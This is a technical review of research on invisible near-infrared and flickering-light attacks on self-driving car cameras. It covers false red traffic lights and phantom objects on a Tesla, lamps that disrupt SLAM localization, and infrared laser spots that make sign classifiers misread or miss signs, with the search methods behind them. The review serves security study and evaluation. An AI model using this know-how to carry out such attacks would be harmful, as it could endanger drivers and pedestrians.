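# Invisible light attacks on the cameras of autonomous vehicles

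## How car cameras record light that people cannot see

An invisible light attack makes a vehicle's software misjudge what lies ahead by using light that the vehicle's camera records but people at the scene do not notice. The software may mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, report a red traffic light where none exists, or fail to detect an object in plain view. Security researchers have tested such attacks since 2021, mostly on cameras and recognition programs in isolation but sometimes on moving cars. Nobody has to touch the vehicle while the attack runs, because the light enters through the camera's lens.

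Car cameras can record two kinds of light that people do not notice. One is near-infrared light, whose wavelengths are just outside the range the eye detects. The other is visible light that switches on and off too fast for the eye to follow. Attacks with each kind exploit a different part of the camera, so a defense against one does little against the other.

This report covers attacks on ordinary colour cameras. Many self-driving vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that sends out laser light and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. According to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022), lidar and radar are usually better at locating an object, while cameras are better at identifying it. Vehicles rely on cameras to read the number on a speed limit sign or the colour of a traffic light, and the other sensors often cannot detect a mistake.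 Attacks on lidar work differently and are outside the scope of this report.

### From the lens to the label

The lens focuses incoming light onto the image sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Most colour cameras have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor. It passes visible light, roughly 400 to 700 nanometres in wavelength, and blocks near-infrared light, which here means roughly 780 to 1000 nanometres. *WAHRSIS* (Dev, Savoy and colleagues, 2016), which describes a camera built to photograph clouds, explains that without the filter the sensor would absorb near-infrared light quite well. Infrared makes up about 52% of the sunlight that reaches the ground, and visible light 43%, according to Li and colleagues.

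A manufacturer can leave out the infrared filter. Cameras that watch the driver usually work in near-infrared by design, according to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026). Dedicated near-infrared cameras for the road ahead are still at the research stage, since they need their own lamps and lose colour. But *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that some vehicles have forward-facing colour cameras without the filter, because the extra light helps at night, and that manufacturers seldom disclose which vehicles these are.

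The colour mosaic sits behind the filter. The cells of a sensor are electrically identical and cannot distinguish colours, so the manufacturer covers each with a tiny red, green or blue filter. The most common arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, two green and one blue. Some automotive sensors replace some of these coloured filters with clear ones to gather more light or to improve the detection of traffic lights.

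The sensor outputs one brightness number per pixel, and a processor turns these numbers into a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps. The processor subtracts the sensor's built-in offset, corrects defective pixels, and fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours (demosaicing). It then rescales the colour channels so that grey objects look grey (white balance) and maps the result to standard colours. Engineers tune these steps for visible light.

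The finished picture goes to a recognition model, normally a neural network. In a one-stage system, a single network both finds and identifies the sign. In a two-stage system, the first network finds signs of any type, the software crops the picture to each sign, and a second network identifies it. Sato and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with 314 classes of sign, explain that a single network needs less computing power but handles so many classes poorly, so it suits driver-assistance systems that need only a few signs. An attack pattern can make the second network in a two-stage system misidentify a sign without affecting the first. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) observe in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that the background can also influence the result in a one-stage system.

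### Why near-infrared light registers, and why it looks magenta

A silicon cell produces a signal when a photon, a single packet of light, has enough energy to free an electron inside the crystal. That minimum energy, the bandgap, is about 1.12 electronvolts for silicon. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so green light at 550 nanometres carries about 2.25 electronvolts, and near-infrared light at 850 and 940 nanometres carries about 1.46 and 1.32, which is still enough to free an electron. Photons have too little energy only beyond about 1100 nanometres, which is where Li and colleagues put the end of silicon's response. The eye detects light with pigments, and its sensitivity fades above 700 nanometres, though the exact limit varies between people.

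Many long-wavelength photons have enough energy to free an electron but pass through the thin silicon without doing so, which weakens the signal. The share of arriving photons that produce an electron is called quantum efficiency. Li and colleagues report that one commercial pixel design made for infrared work reaches 70% at 850 nanometres and 50% at 940. Ordinary pixels are less efficient but still produce a signal, and a bright enough lamp makes up for the lower efficiency.

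Manufacturers choose the dyes in the colour mosaic to separate red from green and green from blue, and rely on the cut filter to block infrared. *Incorporating Near-Infrared Information into Semantic Image Segmentation* (2014), which shows the measured transmission of the mosaic in a Nikon camera, describes the material as transparent to near-infrared. Without the cut filter, near-infrared light reaches all three kinds of cell.

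The colour of near-infrared light in a picture depends on the proportion between the camera's red, green and blue counts. Park and Kang (2016), in *Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images*, split the near-infrared band in two. Between 700 and 800 nanometres, the three filters still differ. The red ones pass somewhat more light than the green and blue, according to the cinema camera maker RED, so light in this range looks reddish. From 800 to 1100 nanometres, Park and Kang found identical responses in the three channels, so the light adds the same amount to each count.

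Suppose a dull red patch has counts of 120 red, 30 green and 30 blue, for an average of 60. Park and Kang define saturation as the difference between the average and smallest counts, divided by the average, which gives 0.5 for this patch. If infrared adds 60 to every channel, the counts become 180, 90 and 90, the average doubles to 120, and the saturation falls to 0.25. The patch is now brighter and more washed out, but its hue is the same because the differences between channels have not changed.

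In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) photographed lamps at 850 and 940 nanometres with two Sony sensors and got magenta each time, not the white or grey that this reasoning predicts. They attribute the colour to infrared being close to red, but a sensor has no measure of closeness and only counts the light that passes each filter. White balance is a more likely cause. Sensors respond most strongly to green (*Lossless White Balance For Improved Lossless CFA Image and Video Compression*, 2020), so processors often turn up the red and blue channels and leave green alone (*Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots*, 2022). With invented multipliers of 2 for red and 1.6 for blue, an infrared signal of 100 in every channel becomes 200 red, 100 green and 160 blue, which is a shade of magenta. Any multipliers that raise red and blue but not green would also shift the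 colour towards magenta.

Dev and colleagues also saw a tint after they had the cut filter removed from a Canon camera. Under automatic white balance its pictures turned reddish, with 24.5% of the values in the red channel at the maximum. The share fell to 0.7% after they reset the balance against a white patch. They attribute the tint to extra leakage through the red filters combined with a white balance designed for an unmodified camera, which seems right for cameras in general. The mix of causes differs from model to model, and so does the tint. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) lists red, purple and magenta as the usual results, and Sato and colleagues also report orange. There may be no tint when infrared is the only light in the scene. The 850-nanometre pictures in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance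 Camera Systems* (2024), taken with a colour camera without its filter, look monochrome.

Software cannot easily remove the infrared from a picture. Each of a pixel's three colour values is the sum of visible and infrared light, and the share that came from infrared cannot be worked out from those values alone. Ordinary colour correction mostly rescales and mixes the channels, and it worked poorly when Park and Kang applied it to pictures containing infrared. For instance, it could not restore the black of fabric that reflects infrared strongly. A recognition model therefore processes an infrared spot on a sign as an ordinary coloured spot.

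### Light that changes too fast to follow

The second way to hide light from people depends on timing. Many image sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another from top to bottom, so each row records a slightly different moment. If the light changes during that sweep, the change appears as a difference between rows. The table shows a lamp flickering while a sensor with only four rows takes one picture of a plain white wall.

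| Moment | Lamp | Row collecting light | Row in the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | top row | bright |
| 2 | off | second row | dark |
| 3 | on | third row | bright |
| 4 | off | bottom row | dark |

When a camera reads its sensor row by row, a flickering LED can put stripes in its picture of a plain wall. The rows' exposures overlap in time, so a short flash brightens a band of neighbouring rows rather than a single one. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which describes experiments at Ben-Gurion University, gives about 30 microseconds as a typical time to read one row. At that rate, a sensor with a thousand rows takes about 30 milliseconds to read, long enough for an LED to switch many times. A global shutter exposes all rows at the same moment, so the same flicker makes whole pictures brighter or darker without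 adding stripes.

A person looking at the wall notices none of this, because the eye gathers light over a much longer time than a row does and responds to the average. The perceived brightness is the lamp's brightness while on times its duty cycle, the share of time it is on, so a lamp that is on half the time looks like a steady lamp half as bright.

People may still see that a lamp is on even when they cannot see it flicker. The Ben-Gurion researchers make this criticism of earlier attacks that lit signs or whole scenes with modulated LEDs, meaning LEDs switched rapidly in a chosen pattern. People cannot see the light from an infrared lamp at all, but a working infrared-cut filter blocks it, whereas no such filter stops visible flicker. An attack can also combine infrared light with the camera's timing. Kühr and colleagues' device spins a row of near-infrared LEDs in front of a sign, and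 it relies on a slow camera because each exposure must last a full turn to record the whole pattern.

### Patterns chosen to mislead

An attacker can blind a camera simply by shining a strong light into its lens, but most of the attacks discussed here try to create an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. The idea goes back about a decade, to work by Szegedy and colleagues on digital images. In the standard form, the attacker starts with a picture *x* whose correct label is *l* and looks for the nearest picture *x′* that the model labels as something other than *l*. The picture has to be the nearest one because people should see no difference between the two.

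A pattern of invisible light can be obvious in the camera's image and still go unnoticed, because the driver looks at the road and cars generally do not display what the recognition camera records. The attacker therefore has less need to keep the altered image close to the original, but faces other limits. A lamp can only add light to a sign, near-infrared offers hardly any choice of colour, and the pattern has to land where the attacker wants it.

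The difficulty of an attack depends on which mistake the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Suppose a network gives a stop sign scores of 0.65 for "stop", 0.20 for "yield" and 0.10 for "25 mph". An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 0.45 between "stop" and "yield". An attack targeting "25 mph" has to close a gap of 0.55 and also overtake "yield". Zimmer and colleagues use this kind of margin to guide their search. They also distinguish a third aim, the hiding attack, which lowers the detector's score for a sign until the detector no longer reports it.

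An attacker with a copy of the model's internals could calculate which changes lower the margin fastest. Few would have one for a production car, so most of the studies assume a black-box attack, designed from the model's outputs alone. The simplest method is guided trial and error. The attacker changes part of the pattern at random, checks the model's scores, keeps the change if the margin shrank, and repeats. In a simulated test on German traffic signs by Zimmer and colleagues, this search found a working pattern in 90.6% of cases on average, after about 123 queries, and did about twice as well as placing the pattern at random. A black-box attacker still needs many sets of scores from the model or a similar one, and both Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues assume that the attacker can get them.

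A pattern that fools a model on one picture may fail when the car moves, because the sign looks larger and the angle changes, or when a cloud passes. The standard solution is expectation over transformation, which *PHANTOM* (2025), a paper on attacks that depend on the viewing angle, describes as the foundation of physical adversarial examples. The attacker simulates many views of the same sign and searches for the pattern that works best on average. Zimmer and colleagues varied the perspective by up to 35 degrees, the lightness by up to 20% and the tilt of the sign by up to 6 degrees, and added blur, different backgrounds and small alignment errors. The Ben-Gurion researchers applied the same method to timing. An attacker with a pulsed light cannot know when the camera will start its next picture, so they averaged over all possible starting moments.

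Such simulations have predicted the effects of real light fairly well, but not consistently. When Zimmer and colleagues ran their search on photographs of signs under real infrared light, it succeeded every time, compared with 88% to 94% of the time with simulated light, so their simulation, if anything, underestimated the attack's success. In Kühr and colleagues' tests, the positions chosen in simulation also worked on real signs, but the resulting wrong labels were often not the predicted ones, mainly because reflections and white balance had changed the red of the sign. This matters little for an untargeted attack like theirs but would matter a great deal for a targeted one.

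### What a success rate counts

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, but the rates are not directly comparable because they count different things. Zimmer and colleagues report the share of test images for which the attack achieved its aim. Kühr and colleagues film a sign for 30 seconds and report the share of frames that the model misread. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also count frames, and report that flickering light caused wrong readings in up to 94% of those recorded as a vehicle passed. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke (2026) counts whole trials. Pulsed light set off a camera's low-visibility response in 10 of 10 trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes each did so in none of 10.

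Ten trials are too few to show that a ten-out-of-ten result is better than 94%. An attack that works only 70% of the time would still succeed in all ten trials about once in every 35 sets of ten. A 30-second clip holds hundreds of frames, but they all show the same sign, filmed with the same camera in the same evening's light, so they are closer to a single observation than to hundreds.

What matters for safety is the share of drives in which the car does the wrong thing, and an attack's success rate per frame does not determine it. If an attack spoils 80 of the 100 frames a car records on its way to a stop sign, the rate is 80% regardless of which frames are spoiled, but the outcome can differ. If the first 80 are spoiled, the car reads the sign correctly over the last stretch and may still stop in time. If the last 80 are spoiled, the outcome depends on whether the software remembers what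 it read at the start.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a large test of commercial systems, found that they commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work almost continuously, because one correct detection can defeat it, while a false sign may need to appear only briefly. When the researchers accounted for this memory, some refinements that had seemed to raise attack success by more than 20% added about 1%. The rest of the driving software can also compensate for detection errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated the detector more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete system, which included tracking, planning and control. Kühr and colleagues chose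 not to test a complete vehicle because planning and control differ so much between platforms that the outcome would depend on the one they picked.

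## Infrared lamps aimed at the camera: false traffic lights and objects

In 2020, research on vehicle sensors gave little reason to worry about infrared LEDs. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) reported that infrared LED light had not affected the camera in one set of experiments, while a laser pointed straight at the camera blinded it for about three seconds. Another review, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), traces this kind of result to work from 2016 and repeats the experimenters' explanation that filters on the camera blocked the infrared. The experimenters did not name the camera, and they inferred the filters only from the lack of any effect.

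An experiment from 2015 had a different result. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, describes laboratory tests of the MobilEye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera that sits behind the windscreen. They placed lamps 50 centimetres to 2 metres from the lens. When they switched on an array of near-infrared LEDs at 50 centimetres in the dark, the picture was almost blank for 5.3 seconds, until just after they switched the array off. In a separate comparison of pictures with the lamps on and off, infrared could make a large difference in the dark but made very little in a room lit to 250 lux.

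Both findings can be true because they concern different cameras. A lamp that blinds a camera without an infrared-cut filter may have no visible effect on the image from a camera with one. Kühr and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker first finds out which kind of camera the target vehicle has.

The Tesla Model 3 apparently has no such filter on its front cameras. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) state this as fact in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper that preceded their 2024 study, but they later cite the 2021 tests described below as their source. There is some independent support in the slides for the 2024 study, where they report confirming that a commodity car with automated driving lacks the filter, but they do not name the model.

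Wang and colleagues used infrared LEDs to produce four effects, three on a Tesla Model 3 and one on a Lincoln MKZ equipped as an industrial self-driving platform. They worked mainly at night, or indoors for the Lincoln.

| Effect | Vehicle | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False red traffic light | Tesla Model 3 | up to about 10 metres | red light on the display, sometimes with a stop line |
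| False objects | Tesla Model 3 | not reported | a truck and a pedestrian on the display that were not there |
| Camera warnings | Tesla Model 3 | not reported | messages that a camera was blocked or blinded |
| Errors in SLAM | Lincoln MKZ | a route of about 0.27 miles | unusable position estimate and six reported interventions |

Wang and colleagues do not report how many times they tried any of these or how often an attempt failed. Their results show that each effect can happen, but include no success rate to compare with those of later studies.

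### A red light on the display

The researchers could not tamper with a working traffic light on a public road, so they put infrared LEDs into a model traffic light about 31 centimetres long. People could see the model but not the light it gave off. The Tesla's display showed a red traffic light and, with the brightest lamps, also the line where the car should stop.

These cameras record near-infrared light as magenta, and red is the traffic-light colour closest to magenta. The shape of the housing presumably helped too. The software did not reject the model for being too small, but when the model was too low, the car classified it as an obstacle.

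According to Wang and colleagues, the Tesla's front cameras distinguish colours less accurately because their colour mosaic has clear filters in place of the green ones. The researchers expect that a camera with an ordinary mosaic could recognise the false signal by its colour, but they do not report testing this.

The brightest lamps worked from about 10 metres at most, and the weakest did not work from any distance. Sato and colleagues later gave the range as 12 metres and linked it to the false objects, but the original measurement was for the false traffic light. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so a false light at this range could cause a sudden jolt but not a normal stop. At 20 kilometres an hour, the same brakes would stop the car in about 2 metres.

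Wang and colleagues report what the display showed, but they do not report that the car braked. They argue that it would stop unexpectedly, which is plausible because the software had already marked a stop line. However, driving software may wait for repeated detections or check a map of known traffic lights before it brakes.

### False objects and camera warnings

The Model 3 combines the pictures from its three forward cameras, so it may reject a false object that appears in only one of them. The researchers therefore blinded two of the cameras with infrared light and used a drone with infrared lamps to put bright spots in the picture from the third. Only one vehicle was in front of the Tesla, and the display had shown it correctly before the attack. During the attack, the display showed a car, a truck and a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues think the software mistook the drone's lamps for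 a vehicle's rear lights, which could explain the truck but less obviously the pedestrian.

No warning appeared when the researchers blinded two of the three cameras, but when they blinded all three, the display showed a warning that the front camera was blocked or blinded. Shining light from a drone into the left side camera also triggered a warning. The researchers count these warnings as an attack on the occupants' experience, because a driver who sees no cause for them may blame a software fault.

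The warnings were accurate, however, and a driver who takes over in response to one is probably safer. The lack of a warning when two cameras were blinded is more worrying, because the car was then relying on a single forward camera and the driver had no way of knowing.

As with the traffic light, Wang and colleagues observed these effects on the display and do not report that the Tesla braked or swerved. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, argues that a false object can trigger hard braking only if it seems close to a moving vehicle or the software predicts that it soon will be.

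### How a lamp becomes a landmark

The fourth effect concerns the car's estimate of its own position. SLAM, short for simultaneous localization and mapping, builds a map of the surroundings while locating the vehicle on it. Cars can use it in places such as indoor car parks, where satellite signals are weak. The Lincoln ran ORB-SLAM2, a widely used open-source design that works from distinctive points in camera pictures, in roughly these steps:

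1. The software searches each picture for key points, which are small spots where the brightness changes sharply. A lit lamp on a dark wall is a strong candidate.
2. It describes the pattern of light and dark around each key point with a short code.
3. It looks for similar codes in a later picture and treats each matching pair as two views of the same thing. The Lincoln did this every six frames, or five times a second.
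4. It calculates where the thing must be from the two directions in which the camera saw it. According to *ORB-SLAM* (2015), which describes the original version, the software checks that the match is geometrically possible, for example that the point lies in front of the camera both times. A point that passes becomes a landmark on the map.
5. It then works out where the camera is by finding the position from which the landmarks would appear where the camera sees them.

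The last step is a least-squares problem. Suppose landmark *i* is at position *P*ᵢ on the map and appears at point *q*ᵢ in the picture. The software looks for the camera position and orientation *T* that minimises

*E*(*T*) = ½ Σ |*q*ᵢ − π(*T*, *P*ᵢ)|²

where π(*T*, *P*ᵢ) is the point at which a camera at *T* would see the landmark.

This calculation assumes that landmarks do not move. Suppose a lamp 10 metres straight ahead goes dark and an identical lamp half a metre to its right lights up. If the focal length is equivalent to 1000 pixels, the bright spot jumps 50 pixels to the right (1000 × 0.5 / 10). Software that mistakes the two lamps for one can attribute the jump only to camera movement, either half a metre to the left or a left turn of about 3 degrees. The same thing happens if someone carries a single lamp half a metre to the right. Simply turning a lamp off does less harm, because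 the software loses a landmark without gaining a false one.

Half a metre is a large error here because the Lincoln drives the straights at 5 miles an hour and moves only about 45 centimetres between comparisons.

Other landmarks reduce the error. If 20 out of 100 landmarks make the same false jump, the estimate shifts by 10 centimetres instead of 50, assuming that all 100 are 10 metres away and the software considers only sideways movement. ORB-SLAM also discards observations that disagree strongly with the rest, which would probably remove those 20. This protection is weakest where real landmarks are scarce, as they are on the bare walls of a car park. If most of the key points are lamps, the software may discard the real landmarks instead.

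When the software recognises a place it has already passed, it can also adjust the whole route to remove the error that has built up (*Persistent Map Saving for Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). According to *ORB-SLAM2* (2016), it must validate the match first, because a false match would distort the map further.

### The car park test

Wang and colleagues placed 74 infrared LEDs around an indoor car park, each blinking slowly on its own schedule, and drove the Lincoln through it at 4 to 5 miles an hour. Without the lamps, the estimated path was smooth and close to the real one. With them it was useless, with breaks in several places and a section that rose into the air. When the researchers compared successive pictures, they found that the software had matched lamps in one picture with different lamps in the next, because the lamps all looked alike and nothing in the background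 distinguished them.

SLAM systems make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so this result is plausible even without a count of runs. *DIDLM* (2024), a collection of driving data from difficult conditions, reports that a later version of the same software often mistook vehicle headlights for key points in low light. In the tests of *IV-SLAM* (2020), reflections and a robot's own shadow caused large tracking errors in ORB-SLAM. In *CLEAR-IR* (2025), the dots from a robot's own infrared emitter produced so many phantom key points that SLAM failed on the unprocessed images.

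The car park test is the only one of the four that may have changed how a vehicle drove. Wang and colleagues write that the car needed six interventions in about 0.27 miles. Their evidence is a plot of the estimated path, on which six numbered arrows mark faults. They don't describe a wrong turn or a driver taking the wheel, so the interventions may just be errors in the estimate.

The Lincoln also carried four lidars, but the published path comes from the camera-based system. Zhang and colleagues note that self-driving cars rely heavily on combining sensors because they need lane-level positioning. An estimate that combined the sensors would probably have kept the path at ground level. Wang and colleagues accept that satellite positioning could reduce the errors outdoors. They present indoor parking as the important case because several companies are developing cars that park themselves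 indoors.

They also derive conditions under which an attacker could push the estimated path in a chosen direction by switching particular lamps. They did not demonstrate this, so the experiment supports the claim that lamps can disrupt SLAM, but not that an attacker can steer it. The conditions call for much faster switching than they used in the car park, and the derivation seems to mistakenly swap the terms for the camera's rotation with those for its movement from place to place.

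### Keeping the light on a moving car

The main objection to the study, raised by Sato and colleagues, is that the attacker would have to aim continuously and precisely at the camera of a moving car. They point out that the 2021 tests did not cover realistic scenarios with moving vehicles. The Lincoln did move, but at little more than walking pace. In their later paper, they add that LED light spreads out as it travels, so a lamp has to be powerful to work from far away.

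This objection is hard to answer for the false objects. The attacker has to blind two cameras and leave the third working, with all three in an area only about 20 centimetres across. The beam is wider from farther away, and if it covers all three cameras it sets off the warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that vibration makes aiming harder as speed increases, and they expect the success rate to fall. They reply that the light is continuous and arrives instantly, which gives the attacker a huge number of attempts in a short time. Repeated attempts would help if one bad frame were enough, but they help much less against software that follows objects from frame to frame, and hardly at all with keeping two cameras blind.

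The need to track a moving car is a weak objection when the lamp is fixed in the scene. An ordinary traffic light reaches approaching cars without following them because it shines over a wide angle, and an infrared lamp in the same housing can do the same. The lamps in the car park did not follow the Lincoln either.

For a fixed lamp, the problem is brightness. When its light spreads over a wide angle, little reaches any one camera, and that amount falls with the square of the distance. A lamp 50 metres away would need about 25 times the output of one 10 metres away to deliver the same amount of light. Sunlight makes this harder because it also contains a lot of near-infrared. Wang and colleagues describe the daytime results as unpredictable. They suggest that stronger lamps would solve the problem, but this has not been tested.

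The attacker also has to install the lamps without being caught. A passer-by might see someone working on a traffic light, and car park staff might find some of the 74 LEDs. Once the lamps are in place, drivers won't notice anything, although the car's software might. Wang and colleagues propose checking for each light's reflection on the road, because they found that the road reflects visible red light better than infrared. Sato and colleagues got around the aiming problem differently, by pointing their light at the traffic sign instead of the car.

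## Infrared laser spots on traffic signs

Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser at a traffic sign. A camera without an infrared-cut filter recorded a coloured spot that people could not see, and the recognition software misread the sign or missed it. The laser did not have to follow the car, because the sign stays still and every approaching camera has to record it.

Researchers first tested infrared laser spots on traffic signs in a small indoor study in 2023, with one camera and two classifiers. Their full study in 2024 added three more cameras, complete sign detectors, outdoor tests and a moving car.

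### Lighting the sign instead of the lens

A traffic sign's surface is rough on the scale of a wavelength and scatters the laser beam in all directions, so any camera facing the sign receives some of the light. The car's distance has little effect on how bright the spot appears in the image. From farther away, less light from the spot reaches the lens, but the spot also covers fewer pixels, so each pixel receives about the same amount.

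A laser is better than an LED for lighting a distant sign because its beam widens more slowly. With the laser 25 metres from a speed limit sign, the attack succeeded every time against the one classifier tested. Beyond that distance, the spot became too faint and spread out, and the success rate fell to zero.

Sato and colleagues also argue that the laser's coherence, meaning that its waves are in step with one another, helps the reflection keep the beam's circular shape. Coherence probably matters less than they suggest, because the camera sees whichever part of the sign the beam lights up, and ordinary light would light up the same circle. Zimmer and colleagues and Kühr and colleagues later fooled classifiers with infrared light from lamps and LEDs, though from 2 metres away or less.

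The attacker gives up most control over the pattern. The researchers used a round spot because it is the easiest shape to make, and they could adjust only its horizontal and vertical position, its diameter and the laser's power. The colour depends on the camera and the surrounding light. Indoors, the main test camera recorded a larger rise in blue than in red or green. Outdoors, it showed the spot as violet or pink in dim light and as orange in brighter light. Sato and colleagues acknowledge in the preliminary study that they could not control the colour precisely.

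### Predicting what the camera will record

Most spots do not fool the software, and testing every possible one on a real sign would take too long. The researchers therefore built a simulation from photographs. They photographed the sign with and without the laser, averaged ten frames of each to reduce noise, and subtracted the average without the laser from the average with it. They could then simulate a spot anywhere on the sign by adding the differences to a clean picture. The differences depended on the colour of the paint, so the researchers adjusted them for the red, white and black areas.

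Sato and colleagues used photographs because a laser spot is hard to draw realistically. Light scattered from neighbouring bumps on the sign travels slightly different distances to the camera, so the waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. This produces a pattern of bright and dark grains called speckle, which defenders can also look for. In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues compare a real spot with two simulated ones, one made by blending in a plain coloured disc and the other by ray tracing, a standard computer graphics method. The classifier gave each of the three pictures a different label.

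The researchers could photograph the laser spot at only some combinations of power and diameter. For the missing spots, they used intermediate frames generated by FILM, a neural network that makes slow-motion video from two similar photographs. Averaging two photographs would have washed out the speckle, because the bright grains of one would fall on the dark grains of the other.

Sato and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that high-quality interpolation is essential. Spots designed with FILM succeeded every time in four indoor tests, while spots designed by fitting a simple curve to each pixel had an average success rate of 95%. Spots designed without interpolation averaged 77.5%, mainly because they did badly against one stop sign classifier.

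The researchers then ran a black-box search for the values that minimise

*F*(*x*, *y*, *D*, *P*) = E[*s*(*t*(*I*(*x*, *y*, *D*, *P*)))]

where *I* is the simulated picture with a spot of diameter *D* and power *P* at position (*x*, *y*), *t* is a random change to that picture, and *s* is the model's score for the correct sign. E is the average over many such changes, which include noise, brightness, rotation and shear. After each round, the search program compares the settings that lowered the score most with all the others, and tries new ones that resemble the better group. With only four numbers to choose, it usually finds a good answer quickly.

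The attacker needs a camera similar to the car's for the photographs and a similar model for the search. The choice of model mattered a lot for stop signs. The researchers tested spots designed for one type of network on three others, and the speed limit attack worked every time. The stop sign attack worked on one of the three when designed with a classifier trained on German signs, and on none when designed with one trained on American signs.

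### How the sign, the angle and the light change the spot

Sato and colleagues attribute the stronger results on speed limit signs to the white background, where the spot stands out more than on the red of stop signs. Three laser wavelengths, from 780 to 980 nanometres, all worked against both signs once the researchers had designed a new spot for each wavelength.

Kühr and colleagues note that road signs are retroreflective, meaning they send much of a headlight's light back towards the car. An infrared spot might therefore look brighter to a camera close to the laser than to one off to the side. In an indoor test with the sign 3 metres away, however, moving the camera 1.5 metres sideways reduced the spot's brightness in the picture by at most 18%. Retroreflected light alone would have almost vanished at that angle, so the camera probably recorded mostly ordinary scattered light.

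The speckle also changes with the viewing angle, which affected the attack more than the loss of brightness did. Sato and colleagues designed spots using pictures taken 2 metres from the sign and 1 metre to the side of the laser, then tested them from 14 camera positions. The spots usually worked when the camera was no more than 1 metre to the side. At 1.5 metres, the stop sign attack always fooled one classifier but never fooled the other. The speed limit attack also fooled one classifier every time but failed against the other at most distances.

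The researchers conclude that this is not a major problem because a lane is only 3 to 3.6 metres wide. But a camera in the middle of such a lane is at least 1.5 metres from a laser at the roadside, and the failures occurred at that distance. The stop sign attack also failed against both classifiers at 2 metres from the sign, although it was designed with pictures taken at that distance. A car that reads the sign correctly only at 2 metres has little room left to stop, so the attack's failure there may not help it much.

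Ambient light weakens the spot because the camera becomes less sensitive in brighter scenes. Each doubling of the room light lowered the spot's brightness by about the same number of levels. A stop sign attack designed at 100 lux worked reliably up to about 230 lux and then failed abruptly, while the speed limit attack worked at every level from 50 to 300 lux. The attacker can compensate with more power, but someone has to adjust the laser as the light changes.

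### Indoor results

The main indoor tests used real aluminium stop signs and American 25 mph speed limit signs, with the camera and the laser 3 metres away and the room at 100 lux. An attack on a single-stage system succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it the wrong label, and successful attacks usually made it miss the sign. For the two-stage systems, Sato and colleagues cropped the signs by hand and tested only the second network, so an attack succeeded if that network gave any wrong label.

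The optimised spots succeeded every time against all eight combinations of sign and model. The models included two families of detector, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and classifiers trained on two American sign datasets, ARTS and LISA, and a German one, GTSRB.

Spots at random positions succeeded in 0% to 20% of cases on stop signs, so optimising the position made a large difference there. On speed limit signs, random spots succeeded in 10% to 100% of cases. The 100% came from a detector whose average precision was only 18.3 out of 100 even without an attack, so the optimised spot's perfect score against it is weak evidence that the attack is effective.

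The random spots in this comparison also had a fixed size and power, while the search could change both. The preliminary study isolates the effect of position better because all its spots had the same size and power. In that study, Sato and colleagues report that random positions fooled the stop sign classifier in 6.75% of pictures and the speed limit classifier in 34%, while the best position fooled both in 100%. Each 100% figure is based on 40 pictures, but these are only ten near-identical frames against each of four backgrounds.

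The four cameras were two automotive models, a Raspberry Pi camera and a Microsoft webcam. Success rates against the classifiers were 100% on three cameras and 90% to 100% on the fourth, an automotive camera with an OmniVision sensor. The researchers had removed that camera's infrared filter, so the result shows that its sensor is vulnerable but not that the camera is vulnerable as sold. The other automotive camera, which has an OnSemi sensor, is a model used with Baidu's Apollo self-driving platform.

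Some detectors resisted the attack when the distance changed. The researchers designed laser spots on a stop sign for a camera 6 metres away and tested them from 4 to 7 metres. Faster R-CNN failed at every distance, but YOLOv3 missed the sign only at 6 metres. A newer version, YOLOv5, missed it every time at 6 and 7 metres but only 10% of the time at 4. Both YOLO models process the whole picture at once, and Sato and colleagues think the sign's surroundings may help them. Both had also been trained on everyday objects, with the stop sign as the only traffic sign, so they had no other sign to confuse it with.

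### Outdoor results

The researchers repeated the tests outdoors at night, at an average of 120 lux, and by day, at 982 lux. They ran ten trials of each experiment with a stationary camera and reported that every trial succeeded. By day they moved the laser from 3 metres to 1.5 metres from the sign, because the power needed at 3 metres would have exceeded their safety limits.

The daytime result should be treated with some caution, since 982 lux is only about twice the light in an office and at most a tenth of full daylight. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would probably fail in strong sunshine without a much more dangerous laser.

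For the moving tests, they put a camera in a car and drove towards the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 kilometres an hour. Here the success rate is the share of video frames that the classifier got wrong. With the OnSemi camera, it was at least 99% for the speed limit sign in every run. The results for the stop sign varied more:

| Time | Classifier's training data | 5 km/h | 8 km/h | 13 km/h |
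|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | ARTS (American signs) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Night | GTSRB (German signs) | 99% | 92% | 85% |
| Day | ARTS (American signs) | 98% | 100% | 91% |
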